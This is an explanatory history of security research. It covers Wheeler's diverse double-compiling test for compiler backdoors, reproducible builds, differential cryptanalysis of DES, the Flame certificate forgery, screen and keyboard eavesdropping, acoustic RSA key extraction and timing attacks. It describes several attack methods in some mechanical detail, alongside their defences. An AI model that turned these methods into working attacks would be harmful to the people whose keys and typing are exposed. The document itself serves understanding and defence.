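Thompson was too pessimistic in concluding that no amount of checking source code would protect people from code they had not written themselves. In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested a test for compiler backdoors in a few sentences, and Wheeler developed it into a paper in 2005 and a doctoral dissertation in 2009, under the name diverse double-compiling.

Suppose a company has a compiler binary A and what is supposed to be its source code S, and A was built by compiling S with itself. The company takes an unrelated compiler, T, and proceeds as follows:

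1. It compiles S with T, which gives a new compiler, B. B's bytes will differ from A's, because T produces different machine code. But if A is honest, B and A should behave identically, because both do what S describes.
2. It compiles S again, this time with B, which gives C.
3. It compares C with A, bit by bit.

If A has no backdoor, the two must be identical, since compilers that behave identically give the same output for the same input. Wheeler's method doesn't need different compilers to produce the same binary, though people often object that they never do. Two C compilers will turn a program that prints 2 + 2 into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. Likewise, when the program is itself a compiler, the different binaries still produce the same output, which here is another compiler.

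Thompson's backdoor would fail this test. An unrelated compiler has no code for recognising the Unix compiler's source, so B and C would both be clean. The two files the company compared would differ, one being 10,724 bytes and the other 12,918.

Wheeler proved the method correct with an automated prover and checked the proof with a second tool. He also tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted, and the test caught the corruption. For the proof to apply, T must be able to compile S, and the compiler that S describes must always give the same output for the same input. The company also has to trust the program that does the comparison and the computers it runs on. T may contain a backdoor, as long as the backdoor doesn't affect this compilation. The defender can choose T after the attacker has finished, or write one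 specially.

The main danger in relying on two apparently unrelated compilers is that an attacker has deliberately corrupted both, or that they share more ancestry than the defender realises. Two teams won't write the same self-copying backdoor by accident. They may still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a task are hard for everyone. In a well-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs.

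Wheeler believes the developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler for building other software from scratch, were the first people besides him to use the method publicly. They compiled Mes on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical binaries. Wheeler welcomed the result but thought it added only limited confidence, because all three compilers were GCC and the systems shared many components.

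Passing Wheeler's test shows only that the binary matches the source. Any harmful code in the source will also be in the binary, but reading the source is again a worthwhile way to look for it. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015, which for a time quietly added data-collection calls to the programs it compiled. His test would not normally detect this.

### Reproducible builds

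A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets exactly the same binary. Several people can then build a program independently and compare their results with the version the vendor distributes. An implant like SUNSPOT would cause a mismatch, because it existed only on SolarWinds' machine.

In practice, builds of the same source differ for trivial reasons. They may record the time, the directory or the user's name, or process files in a random order. When Cox compiled the same backdoored compiler from two files with different names, the binaries differed in six bytes because each contained its file's name. Developers have to remove such differences one by one. Debian, a large Linux distribution, has been doing so across all its packages. The Go team used reproducible builds to verify Ubuntu's copy of the Go tools without using Ubuntu. Where exact reproduction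 is too hard, Wheeler recommends checking that the differences are harmless, such as dates. For iPhone apps, even comparing builds is difficult because Apple encrypts the copies it distributes.

Reproducible builds alone would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because anyone who built from the release archive would have got the same malicious library. Finding the extra build script required comparing the archive with the public repository. Reproducible builds also don't expose Thompson's backdoor if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, since everyone will get the same corrupted result. Exposing it requires using a different compiler or building the usual one from scratch.

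### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Building from scratch means starting with a binary so small that a person can check every byte. The stage0 project begins with a program that does little more than turn pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Developers use it to build a slightly better tool, then an assembler, then a simple C compiler, and eventually GCC. In 2023 the developers of Guix, another Linux distribution, announced that they could build their system this way from a seed of 357 bytes. They still needed a much larger ready-made binary and an existing operating-system kernel to run the build. A related project, builder-hex0, supplies a tiny kernel to replace the existing one. In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau published a C toolchain that starts instead from the Unix command shell, a program that exists in several independent versions.

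The Go team takes a less radical approach and never requires a version of the Go compiler to compile itself. Each version can be built with an earlier one, back to Go 1.4, which is written in C. A backdoor that exists only in a Go binary therefore cannot persist, and a sceptic can start the chain of builds with any suitable C compiler.

Even with a small seed, people still have to read the enormous source code of all the later stages, and the seed runs on a processor that somebody else made. Thompson warned that backdoors would get harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-installed one in microcode, the instructions inside the processor itself, would be almost impossible to find. Wheeler's method works for chips in principle, but he admits that showing two chips are equal is much harder than showing two files are. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a processor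 backdoor, A2, that needed as little as one extra logic gate and that a single employee at a chip factory could add. A chip whose circuits the owner configures after buying it offers partial protection, because the manufacturer knows less about what to sabotage. Gabriel Somlo used this principle to build a complete computer that could run Linux and rebuild its own software. In 2020 it ran at about 65 megahertz, a small fraction of the speed of an ordinary laptop.

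## Attacks that intelligence agencies knew before the public, 1974 to 2018

Karger and Schell published their compiler attack in June 1974, so anyone who read the report could start thinking about defences. That same year, an IBM team designing a cipher for public use already knew of a powerful, unpublished attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM strengthened its cipher against the attack and, after talks with the NSA, kept quiet about it. Public researchers did not publish the method until 1990.

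*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) described what the cipher's designers had known. Don Coppersmith had helped to design the cipher, which became the US Data Encryption Standard in 1977. The National Bureau of Standards had asked for candidates because banks and government offices needed a cipher. Dickie George, an NSA mathematician who had helped to evaluate the candidates, said in a talk that only two were acceptable (Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011). One of those was based on a one-time pad. George said it would have been secure, but that managing the keys would have been "horrendous".

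### How differential cryptanalysis works

DES encrypts 64-bit blocks under a 56-bit key in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with key bits and sends the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. An attacker can't calculate how one message changes through the rounds, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box.

An attacker can get round this by encrypting two messages and following only the difference between them. Suppose the message bits heading for an S-box are a in one encryption and b in the other, and both are XORed with the same key bits k. The difference between the two S-box inputs is (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b. The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference without knowing either input.

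The S-box then turns a given input difference into some output differences more often than others. In one of Coppersmith's examples, 32 pairs of inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100, and eight of those pairs give the output difference 0010. If the 32 pairs were spread evenly over the 16 possible output differences, each would occur for only two pairs. An attacker who guesses 0010 therefore has a one in four chance of being right.

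An attacker chains such predictions into a pattern of differences that runs through the cipher, then has the target encrypt many pairs of messages with the right starting difference. When a pair of ciphertexts shows the predicted final difference, the attacker assumes the pair followed the whole pattern and works out which key bits fit. Over many such pairs, the correct key bits come up more often than any wrong candidate.

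The best pattern against DES disturbs three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. It holds at the three boxes with probabilities of 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, or about 1 in 234 for all three together. It has to hold through six such rounds, so only about one pair in 1.6 × 10¹⁴ follows it. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) gives a similar figure for the number of messages the attack needs. Trying every key takes up to 7.2 × 10¹⁶ encryptions, hundreds of times as many, but an attacker can do that on his own computer. The differential attack requires the target's machine, which holds the secret key, to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of the attacker's choosing. Coppersmith reasonably called that infeasible.

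### What IBM and NSA knew

IBM called the method the "T attack" internally. Coppersmith lists the rules the team adopted to resist it. One rule was that, for any input difference, no more than eight of the 32 pairs could give the same output difference. This capped the attacker's chance at each active S-box at one in four. Other rules made differences spread to more S-boxes. The team also arranged the eight tables to make the three-box pattern as unlikely as it could.

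Coppersmith was defending his own work 20 years later, but the design of DES supports his account. Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to its structure made it much weaker, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the designers had not known about the attack. Ciphers whose designers didn't know about the attack resisted it poorly, including versions of FEAL, a Japanese cipher claimed to be better than DES in several respects, and of Lucifer, IBM's earlier design. In 1976, Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford worked out several of the DES design rules from the published tables, although the attack that explained the rules was still secret.

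The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) describes a September 1977 workshop where participants complained that IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that NSA's testing had produced sensitive information, which NSA had asked it not to discuss publicly. Many outsiders suspected a trap door. Coppersmith says IBM withheld the criteria because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and ended the United States' advantage over other countries.

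Both IBM and NSA evidently knew the attack by about 1974, but it is unclear whether they discovered it independently. NSA's *Richard “Dickie” George* credits George with creating it, and says academics took another 18 years to rediscover it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Codebreaker Dickie George Inducted Into National Cryptologic Hall of Honor* (2023) adds that it was the main tool for checking DES. Coppersmith doesn't say whether IBM found the method alone or learned it from NSA. Accounts of the S-boxes also differ. George said in 2011 that NSA "had to change" them, but the Senate committee had concluded that NSA only "indirectly assisted" with their structure and that IBM made all the decisions. George, who had spent a year going through the records, admitted that different teams' notes disagreed.

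Although NSA helped with DES, the committee found that NSA had also convinced IBM to accept a shorter key, which left the cipher exposed to the widely understood attack of trying every possible key. At a workshop in 1976, one scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do this within a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, found a DES key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

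In the early 1990s the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which looks for combinations of input and output bits that agree noticeably more or less than half the time. It needs less text than differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker doesn't have to choose the messages. Coppersmith wrote that a stronger rule for the S-boxes would have made DES more resistant to this attack, but that as far as he remembered the team had not used it. The most likely reason is that IBM didn't know the attack, though NSA might have known it and not told IBM.

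### GCHQ and public-key cryptography

Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, had a similar lead in a defensive technique, public-key cryptography. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, essentially a special case of RSA, and Malcolm Williamson soon added a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography and a key-agreement method in 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman devised RSA in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997.

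GCHQ was ahead by roughly six years on the idea of public-key cryptography and four on RSA. This lead was much shorter than IBM's on differential cryptanalysis, which IBM knew about 16 years before it was published. But GCHQ kept its work secret for another two decades after outsiders had caught up, so nothing public in 1990 showed that it had been ahead.

### The forged certificate in Flame

Signing a file digitally normally means signing its hash, a short string that a hash function computes from the whole file. MD5, a hash function from 1991, produces 128-bit hashes. If someone constructs two files with the same MD5 hash, called a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

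Flame was espionage malware that investigators discovered in May 2012, mainly in Iran. It spread across local networks by posing as Windows Update, and Windows accepted it because it carried a valid Microsoft signature. Microsoft had been moving away from the MD5 hash function since at least 2008 but had overlooked a licensing service that still used it. Flame's creators got this service to sign a harmless certificate, then transferred the signature to a malicious one with the same hash.

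This type of attack was already public. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced MD5 collisions in 2004. In 2007 Marc Stevens and colleagues published a stronger version, the chosen-prefix collision, in which an attacker starts with two different, meaningful texts and adds calculated blocks to each until the hashes match. They used it to forge a certificate in 2008. Flame's certificate was valid from 19 February 2010.

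Stevens showed in *Counter-cryptanalysis* that the collision could be detected from the malicious certificate alone, although the innocuous one was never found. The known attacks use only a small number of differences between the two files. His program tries each difference, calculates what the missing file's block would have been, and checks whether the two hashes match. It found four blocks of collision material in Flame's certificate in 0.03 seconds. Flame's creators had used a technique descended from differential cryptanalysis to steer differences through MD5, but their method matched no published attack.

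*Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, a close reconstruction by Fillinger and Stevens, found significant expertise in Flame's MD5 collision attack but "no indications at all of superior techniques". Early reactions had somewhat overstated the attack's sophistication. *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame*, a slide presentation, quotes Stevens as concluding that the design was "partly based on world-class cryptanalysis". Fillinger and Stevens estimated that one collision required 2⁴⁹·³ MD5 calculations, about 27 times as many as the best public attack. A university group could do this, since it would take about 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on 560 cores. Stevens had noted that part of Flame's search suited massively parallel hardware, so the practical difference between the attacks may have been smaller.

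Flame therefore used a secret variant of a public attack, not a secret attack class. Stevens guessed that its creators began work after his team's 2007 publication and before the team released a free toolkit in 2009. They may have withheld better methods, but Fillinger and Stevens thought they had little reason to, because it was not publicly known that investigators could reconstruct a collision attack from one file, and a cautious attacker could have used the free toolkit. Malware experts were nearly certain that a state had built Flame. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, attributed it to the United States and Israel.

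### The denial over Spectre and Meltdown

Researchers disclosed the related attacks Spectre and Meltdown in January 2018. Some of the vulnerable processor designs were about 20 years old, so people asked whether the NSA had already known about the flaws. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said the agency had neither known about them nor exploited them. When sceptics looked for loopholes in his wording, he replied that there were "no lawyerly caveats", according to Defense One's *How Long Did the US Government Know about Spectre and Meltdown?* (2018).

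Joyce was in a good position to know, having run NSA's offensive hacking division until a year earlier. Tom's Guide's *NSA Didn't Know of Meltdown, Spectre, Trump Cyber Czar Says* reports that he also argued NSA would have put flaws this serious through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw. Techdirt's *NSA Denies Prior Knowledge Of Meltdown, Spectre Exploits* (2018) records his claim that the government would "never" put a major company like Intel at such risk. That claim is hard to believe, because by most accounts NSA had used a serious Windows flaw for years until somebody stole its attack code. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm used that code to disrupt hospitals and companies around the world.

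Alan Lynn, the general in charge of the Pentagon's network agency, seemed to contradict Joyce on 11 January when he told an audience that "we've known about it for a little while". The Pentagon later said he had meant press reports from May 2017 about other possible flaws in chips. That is plausible, since researchers had published work on Intel chips that year, but a press office would say the same if it were untrue. Intel had warned some Chinese manufacturers before it told the US government. Digital Trends, citing Reuters, reports that the company saw no need to warn the agencies because it had no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

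The Pentagon's own computers are better evidence for the denial, because tens of thousands of them contained the affected chips. NSA had quietly strengthened DES, a cipher that American banks and government offices were going to use, but there is no public sign that it took similar steps to protect these computers. This is only moderate evidence, because protecting so many machines would have risked revealing the secret. Joyce also spoke only for NSA, so his statement doesn't cover what other countries' agencies knew.

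### Has the lead shrunk?

The lead over public researchers seems to shrink across these cases. IBM and NSA were about 16 years ahead on differential cryptanalysis, and GCHQ was four to six years ahead on public-key cryptography, but Flame's creators used a less efficient attack than the best public one. Public researchers were the first known to discover Rowhammer, Spectre and fault attacks on RSA. Power analysis is a mixed case, because American engineers had studied power-line modulation in cipher machines in the 1950s.

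But any long leads that began recently would not be visible yet. If agencies had always been 20 years ahead of the public, an observer in 2018 would find no secret discoveries made since 2000 and might conclude that the agencies had stopped making them. If the lead varied between five and 30 years, the observer would see only the shorter leads from that period. The cases also differ too much to form a trend. DES was a standard meant to last for years, while Flame needed a forgery that worked well enough to use.

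The growth of public research is the better argument for a smaller lead. When the standards bureau asked NSA for help in 1972, the agency had a near-monopoly on serious cryptographic expertise. George said that it lost the monopoly after DES, which gave outsiders a real problem to work on, and that NSA had greatly underestimated how the internet would bring them together. Thousands of public cryptographers have very likely narrowed the gap in their own subject. The argument is weaker for attacks that depend on unpublished chip designs or expensive equipment.

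### What silence shows

Silence about an attack is very weak evidence that nobody knows it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance an agency knows a particular attack, and that an agency that knows it stays silent 95% of the time. An agency that doesn't know the attack always stays silent. Silence then lowers the chance that the agency knows from 50% to about 49%. A flat denial is stronger evidence, because an official who knew could have refused to comment instead.

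Unexplained precautions are more informative. The odd regularities in the S-boxes were public from the start, as was IBM's refusal to explain them. In 1954, the Soviet Union published strangely strict interference limits for teleprinters. An outsider could have inferred from either that somebody knew of a danger, though probably not what it was.

The confirmed cases are also a biased sample, because historians can count only what agencies declassify or what investigators and leakers expose. IBM's team discussed differential cryptanalysis publicly only after Biham and Shamir had published it. If agencies usually wait for outsiders to rediscover an attack, those that outsiders never find will stay off the list, so the list understates both the number of secret discoveries and how long they stay secret. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because agencies like to announce that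 they were first, as NSA did when it honoured George, and seldom announce what they missed. The proportion of known cases in which an agency was ahead is therefore probably too high.

Even the DES disclosure was incomplete. Shortly before their book went to press, Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES his team had known, and he refused to answer.

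## Eavesdropping on screens, keyboards and processors, 1985 to 2026

American engineers had known since 1943 that cipher machines could radiate their plaintext, but few people outside governments gave such leaks much thought until 1985. That year Wim van Eck, who worked in a laboratory of the Dutch post and telephone company PTT, described in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* how to read a computer screen from a distance with an ordinary television set. Most people had believed that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could eavesdrop on digital machines, so manufacturers had left ordinary business computers unprotected.

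### Why a screen broadcasts its picture

A cathode-ray tube draws its picture with an electron beam that sweeps across the screen line by line, from top to bottom, dozens of times a second. The video signal switches the beam on for a bright dot and off for a dark one. The terminals of the 1980s amplified this signal to several hundred volts, far more than any other data signal inside them. Any wire carrying a changing current acts as an antenna, so the terminal radiated the signal as radio waves. Because the signal switches so sharply, its energy spreads over much of the radio spectrum, including the television bands. A television of the time drew its picture in the same order, so a set tuned to the right frequency received the dots in the correct sequence.

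The emissions lacked only the synchronisation pulses that a television uses to start each line and each picture at the right time. Without them the text drifts across the screen. Van Eck generated the pulses with about $15 worth of parts, an adjustable oscillator and a frequency divider. He thought any electronics amateur could build the device within a few days.

None of the terminals van Eck tested exceeded the proposed limits on radio interference, which existed to protect broadcasts rather than secrecy. A normal television still showed a clear picture of the screen about 50 metres from a terminal in a plastic case, and about 10 metres from one in a metal case. His often-repeated figure of one kilometre was an estimate that assumed a better antenna and more favourable frequencies.

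His practical trials were still persuasive. His team parked a car outside a building and photographed text from a word processor inside as it appeared on a television in the car. In February 1985 they repeated this in London for a BBC programme, using a van with a ten-metre mast. Many people watched them in daylight, but "nobody asked what we were doing". PTT had also received complaints from people whose televisions were accidentally picking up the screens of a nearby travel agency.

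### Reflected light and flat panels

Van Eck's trick works poorly on later screens, which draw 20 to 150 million dots a second, because a television receiver responds too slowly to separate neighbouring dots. Markus Kuhn, in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* (2006), explains how faster receivers and digital processing solved the problem. A computer sends the same picture to its screen 60 to 85 times a second, so an eavesdropper can average many copies until the text stands out from the noise. The eavesdropper has to match the computer's refresh frequency to about eight digits. This also helps to isolate the target, because even two identical computers side by side run at slightly different frequencies, and averaging at one computer's frequency turns the other's picture into a uniform blur.

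Kuhn also read screens from reflected light. The glow of each dot on a cathode-ray tube starts to fade as soon as the beam moves on, so the total light from the screen flickers in step with the video signal. A telescope and a very fast light sensor can pick up this flicker from the wall behind the computer or from the user's face, if there isn't too much other light. The afterglow of earlier dots blurs the signal, but it fades in a regular pattern, so Kuhn could measure it and remove the blur mathematically.

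Flat panels update a whole row of dots at once, which defeats this optical attack. But Kuhn found some of them considerably easier to read by radio than many cathode-ray tubes, because the fast digital cable to the panel radiates. Without a directional antenna, he read text from a Toshiba laptop 10 metres away, through three plasterboard walls, in an office building with more than a hundred other computers. By 2006 a circuit board costing a few hundred euros could do the signal processing that had once required a rack of equipment. However, Kuhn knew of few published cases in which an attacker had gained anything from such emissions.

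### The sound of typing

An eavesdropper with a microphone can identify many keystrokes from their sound. In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* (2004), Asonov and Agrawal trained a neural network on 100 recorded clicks of each of 30 keys. It then identified 79% of 300 new clicks recorded from about half a metre away, and its top three guesses included the right key for 88%. With a parabolic microphone, the researchers could tell two keys apart from 15 metres away in a noisy office. Keys sound different mainly because they strike the plate underneath in different places, much as a drum sounds different when struck at its edge. When the researchers swapped the moving parts of two keys, the network still identified the keys by their position.

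At 79% accuracy per key, an attacker using this method would recover a full eight-character password on the first attempt only about 15% of the time. The attacker also needed labelled recordings from the victim's own keyboard, because the network's first guess was right for only about a quarter of the clicks from another keyboard of the same model.

Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar (2005), in *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited*, removed the need for labels by treating the recording as a simple substitution cipher. Their program sorts the clicks into about 50 groups by sound, then looks for the assignment of letters to groups that best fits English, in which *th* is common and *tj* is not. It corrects the spelling and grammar, retrains using the words most likely to be right as labelled examples, and repeats the process.

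The program recovered 92% to 96% of the characters from recordings of 12 to 27 minutes made with a $10 microphone, although a person had to correct the detection of keystrokes in three of the four recordings. Once trained, it could also attack random passwords typed by the same person on the same keyboard. It found 90% of five-letter passwords within 20 guesses, out of nearly 12 million possibilities.

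Deep learning has improved recognition further. Park, Ayati and Cai (2025), in *Improving Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards Using Transformers and Large Language Models*, report that networks originally designed for images brought gains of 5.0% on phone recordings and 5.9% on Zoom recordings. But Maurya (2026), in *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, used recordings of 53 people on 37 laptop keyboards and found that strong models lost about 40 percentage points of accuracy on keyboards absent from their training. The models had largely learned to recognize the sound of the keyboard rather than the key. Training designed to make a model ignore the keyboard's own sound cut the loss to under 18 points.

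An attacker can avoid that problem by learning from the victim's typing alone, as Zhuang's group did, and language models have greatly reduced the amount of typing this takes. Okada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text*, needed only 150 keystrokes, about half a minute of fast typing. Older methods choose a letter for each group of sounds and correct the text afterwards, whereas Okada's program keeps several candidates for each group until a language model has processed the whole passage. Across four laptops and three texts, the reconstructions scored 0.941 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, while two older methods scored 0.397 and 0.311 even with a language model correcting their output.

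The attack also often scored above 0.9 with 150 to 250 keystrokes in harder conditions, including from three metres away, through a wall with a contact microphone, and over an online meeting without effective noise suppression. It works only on ordinary prose, so it can't recover a random password. A person also has to check the detected keystrokes and pick out one press of the space bar by ear.

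### Hearing an RSA key

Sound can also reveal secrets that nobody types. A processor's power consumption changes with its work, which makes components in its voltage regulator vibrate, sometimes with a faint whine. Microphones can't pick out individual operations, because a processor goes through billions of cycles a second, while common microphones record frequencies only up to about 20 kHz and ultrasound microphones up to a few hundred kHz. In 2011 Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues still expected acoustic measurements to be of low quality. In 2013 Genkin, Shamir and Tromer extracted complete 4096-bit RSA keys from the sound of laptops running the encryption program GnuPG (*RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*).

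The attackers sent the laptop ciphertexts that made a single bit of the key affect its work for a large fraction of a second. GnuPG does half of each decryption modulo the secret prime q, and anyone who learns q can work out the whole key. The attacker finds q one bit at a time, starting with the highest. For each unknown bit, the attacker prepares a test number made up of the bits already known, then a 0, then all 1s. If the next bit of q is 1, the test number is smaller than q, so reducing it modulo q leaves its long run of 1s unchanged. If the bit is 0, the reduction subtracts q and leaves a random-looking remainder.

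In a five-bit example, the attacker knows only that q starts with 1, and so tests 23 (10111 in binary). Reducing 23 modulo q leaves 23 if q is 29 (11101), but 4 if q is 19 (10011). In the real attack, the attacker also adds the public number n to the test number, because GnuPG skips the reduction when the number is no longer than q. Adding n doesn't change the remainder, since n is a multiple of q.

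GnuPG then multiplies by the result 2,048 times. Its fast multiplication method subtracts one half of the number from the other. If the number is nearly all 1s, the halves almost cancel and leave long stretches of zeros, which GnuPG skips to save time. A random-looking number leaves hardly any. For the first bits of the attack, a 1 in the key makes GnuPG take this shortcut 172,032 times in one decryption. Each shortcut is too brief to hear, but together they shift the pitch of the whine for hundreds of milliseconds. The attacker infers the bit from the pitch and prepares the next ciphertext. Once half of q is known, the attacker can calculate the rest with a method Don Coppersmith devised.

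The attacker also has to get the laptop to decrypt these ciphertexts. Enigmail, a popular e-mail plugin, decrypted incoming messages automatically if the user had recently entered the password, so the attacker could send the ciphertexts by e-mail, perhaps made to look like spam.

Extracting a key from a ThinkPad T61 took about an hour. On some laptops with a lower-pitched whine, the attack worked with a mobile phone 30 centimetres away, a sensitive microphone at one metre, or the same microphone in a $40 parabolic dish at four metres. Older machines tended to leak more. The researchers could also measure the signal as a small voltage on the laptop's metal parts, by touching them with a bare hand or connecting to the far end of a ten-metre network cable.

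Several obvious precautions failed. Background noise did not hide the signal, because the noise in a typical room is mostly below 10 kHz and easy to filter out. Giving the processor other work lowered the pitch of the signal, which made it easier to record. GnuPG had recently changed its code to stop an attack through the processor's cache, and that change helped the listeners by making the multiplications more regular. Metal enclosures that block radio emissions have ventilation holes that let sound out.

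### Filming a power light

In 2023 Ben Nassi and colleagues recovered keys from video of a power light, whose brightness varies slightly with the device's power consumption. Sixty pictures a second would normally be far too few, but most cameras record each picture row by row, so a light that fills the frame gives a separate reading for each row, or tens of thousands a second. They filmed the light on a smart-card reader with an internet-connected security camera 16 metres away and recovered the card's 256-bit signing key. The attack relied on a known flaw in the card, whose signing time depended on secret data.

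### Covert channels across an air gap

All these attacks read data from a machine running uncompromised software, whereas an air-gap covert channel needs malware already inside a computer that has no network connection. Kuhn and Anderson made a screen display patterns that a cheap radio could pick up in nearby rooms, at about 50 bits per second, and expected a range of several hundred metres with a better antenna. Mordechai Guri and colleagues later sent 13 to 60 bytes per second by radio to a mobile phone up to seven metres away, and up to eight bits per hour by heat between computers 40 centimetres apart.

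### What protection costs

Van Eck estimated that shielding could double or triple the price of a terminal, because the screen, cables, keyboard and air vents all need gaps in the metal. He proposed drawing the picture's lines in a secret, changing order, which would cost about $20 and scramble the image on an eavesdropper's television. He considered this adequate for homes and most offices, though he was also seeking a patent on it. Putting many terminals in one room, as American signals sites had done with teleprinters, didn't hide any of them, because each radiated most strongly at its own frequencies.

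Keeping eavesdroppers at a distance is often cheaper than protecting equipment against someone nearby. Many governments sort rooms and equipment into zones according to how close an outsider can get. Kuhn judged that almost any product that meets civilian interference rules is safe if nobody can come within a kilometre. Protecting it against someone a few metres away can cost several times its price.

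Filtered fonts are a defence that costs almost nothing. A radio eavesdropper on a cathode-ray tube receives mainly the sharp changes in brightness along each line, so Kuhn and Anderson slightly softened the vertical edges of letters. Users could see practically no difference, but the text disappeared from the researchers' receiver even with the antenna right next to the screen. They estimated that filtering gave 10 to 20 decibels of protection, which in open space would force an eavesdropper to come roughly three to ten times closer. However, their receiver was little more sophisticated than a modified television, so better equipment might still have picked something up. For digital cables, Kuhn suggested randomising the least significant bits of each pixel's colour. The noise repeats each time the picture is refreshed, so averaging does not easily remove it.

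The effective remedy for RSA is blinding, which randomises each ciphertext before the computer decrypts it and adds one exponentiation, which is usually quick. GnuPG's developers released countermeasures on the day the acoustic attack became public. Blinding stops a listener from extracting the key, but the listener can still tell which of several keys a computer is using.

Typing is harder to protect. Rubber keyboards and touchscreens are quieter but cost more and are less comfortable. Zhuang's attack still worked on two keyboards sold as quiet. Adding a smart card or a one-time code to a password protects the login but not anything else the user types.

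Even expensive shielding can fail against attacks that its tests did not consider. Some standards apparently cover only signals that originate inside the equipment. Kuhn and Anderson report that a reader of an early draft of their paper had extracted data from certified American equipment by aiming a microwave beam at it.

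## Timing and power analysis, 1995 to 2026

Anyone who exchanges messages with a computer can measure how long it takes to reply, without having to get fairly close to it like an eavesdropper with an antenna or a microphone. In *Announce*, a Usenet post that made the front page of the New York Times, Kocher (1995) warned that attackers could find secret keys from such measurements. The browser company Netscape paid Paul Kocher, an independent security consultant, $1,000 for the discovery.

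Programmers already knew that timing could give away a password. A program that compares a typed password with the real one letter by letter, and stops at the first mismatch, runs slightly longer for each correct letter. Markus Kuhn, then a student, wrote in reply to Kocher's post that somebody had used timing about a year earlier against a smart card for European pay-TV. But Kocher could recover a cipher's whole key from its timing, when most people had expected timing to reveal very little, perhaps the number of 1s in the key.

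### Finding an exponent bit by bit

Kocher's full paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), begins with a simple program that computes yˣ mod n, where the attacker knows y and n, and x is the secret exponent. Like simple RSA code, the program squares a running result for each bit of x and also multiplies it by y when the bit is 1.

The time a multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved. An attacker who knows the first few bits of x can carry out the steps that use them himself, so he knows which numbers the program will handle next. For each message y, he can then predict how long the next step will take if the next bit is 0 and how long if it is 1.

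Suppose a few multiplications are extremely slow. The attacker picks a message for which a key bit of 1 would force the program to do one of them. If the program still finishes quickly, the bit must be 0.

Real differences are much smaller, so the attacker needs many messages and some statistics. Suppose the calculation has w steps, and each step's duration varies from message to message with variance V, independently of the other steps. The total time then has variance wV, ignoring measurement error. The attacker guesses the next bit and subtracts the predicted time of that step from every measurement. A correct guess removes the step's contribution, which lowers the variance to (w − 1)V. A wrong guess subtracts unrelated times, which raises it to (w + 1)V. The attacker keeps the guess that lowers the variance, then uses the same measurements to find the next bit.

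Kocher tested this on RSAREF, a free encryption library, using a 256-bit exponent on a 120 MHz Pentium. One calculation took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of only 235 microseconds. RSAREF processes the exponent two bits at a time, so there are four candidates at each step. With 250 timings, the correct candidate gave a lower variance than a wrong one in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88.5%. His theory had predicted about 84%.

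At that rate, an attacker would have less than one chance in five million of getting all 127 pairs right in a single pass. But mistakes are easy to notice, because after one wrong choice all later predictions are wrong too and none of the candidates lowers the variance. The attacker can then go back and try the next most likely candidate. Each correct choice also makes later ones easier, because it leaves less unexplained variation.

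### Random delays and blinding

Within a day, several people had suggested defences. Hal Finney proposed doing the multiplication at every bit and throwing away the result when the bit is 0. He soon withdrew the idea, because the bit still affects the value that enters the next step, and so how long that step takes.

Random delays are another obvious remedy, but an attacker can average them out. In Kocher's example, a system's timings have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and an attacker can break it with 1,000 measurements. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second makes the noise 100 times larger. The number of measurements needed grows with the square of the noise, so the attacker needs 10,000 times as many, or 10 million. That would stop most attackers, but it is a tiny margin by cryptographic standards, and users would have to wait several seconds for each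 operation. Doubling the delay only quadruples the attacker's work, whereas adding one bit to a key doubles the work of guessing it with almost no extra computation for the defender.

Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, replied to Kocher with the two remedies that programmers still use. One is to make every operation take the same time whatever the data. The other is blinding, which stops the attacker from predicting the intermediate values.

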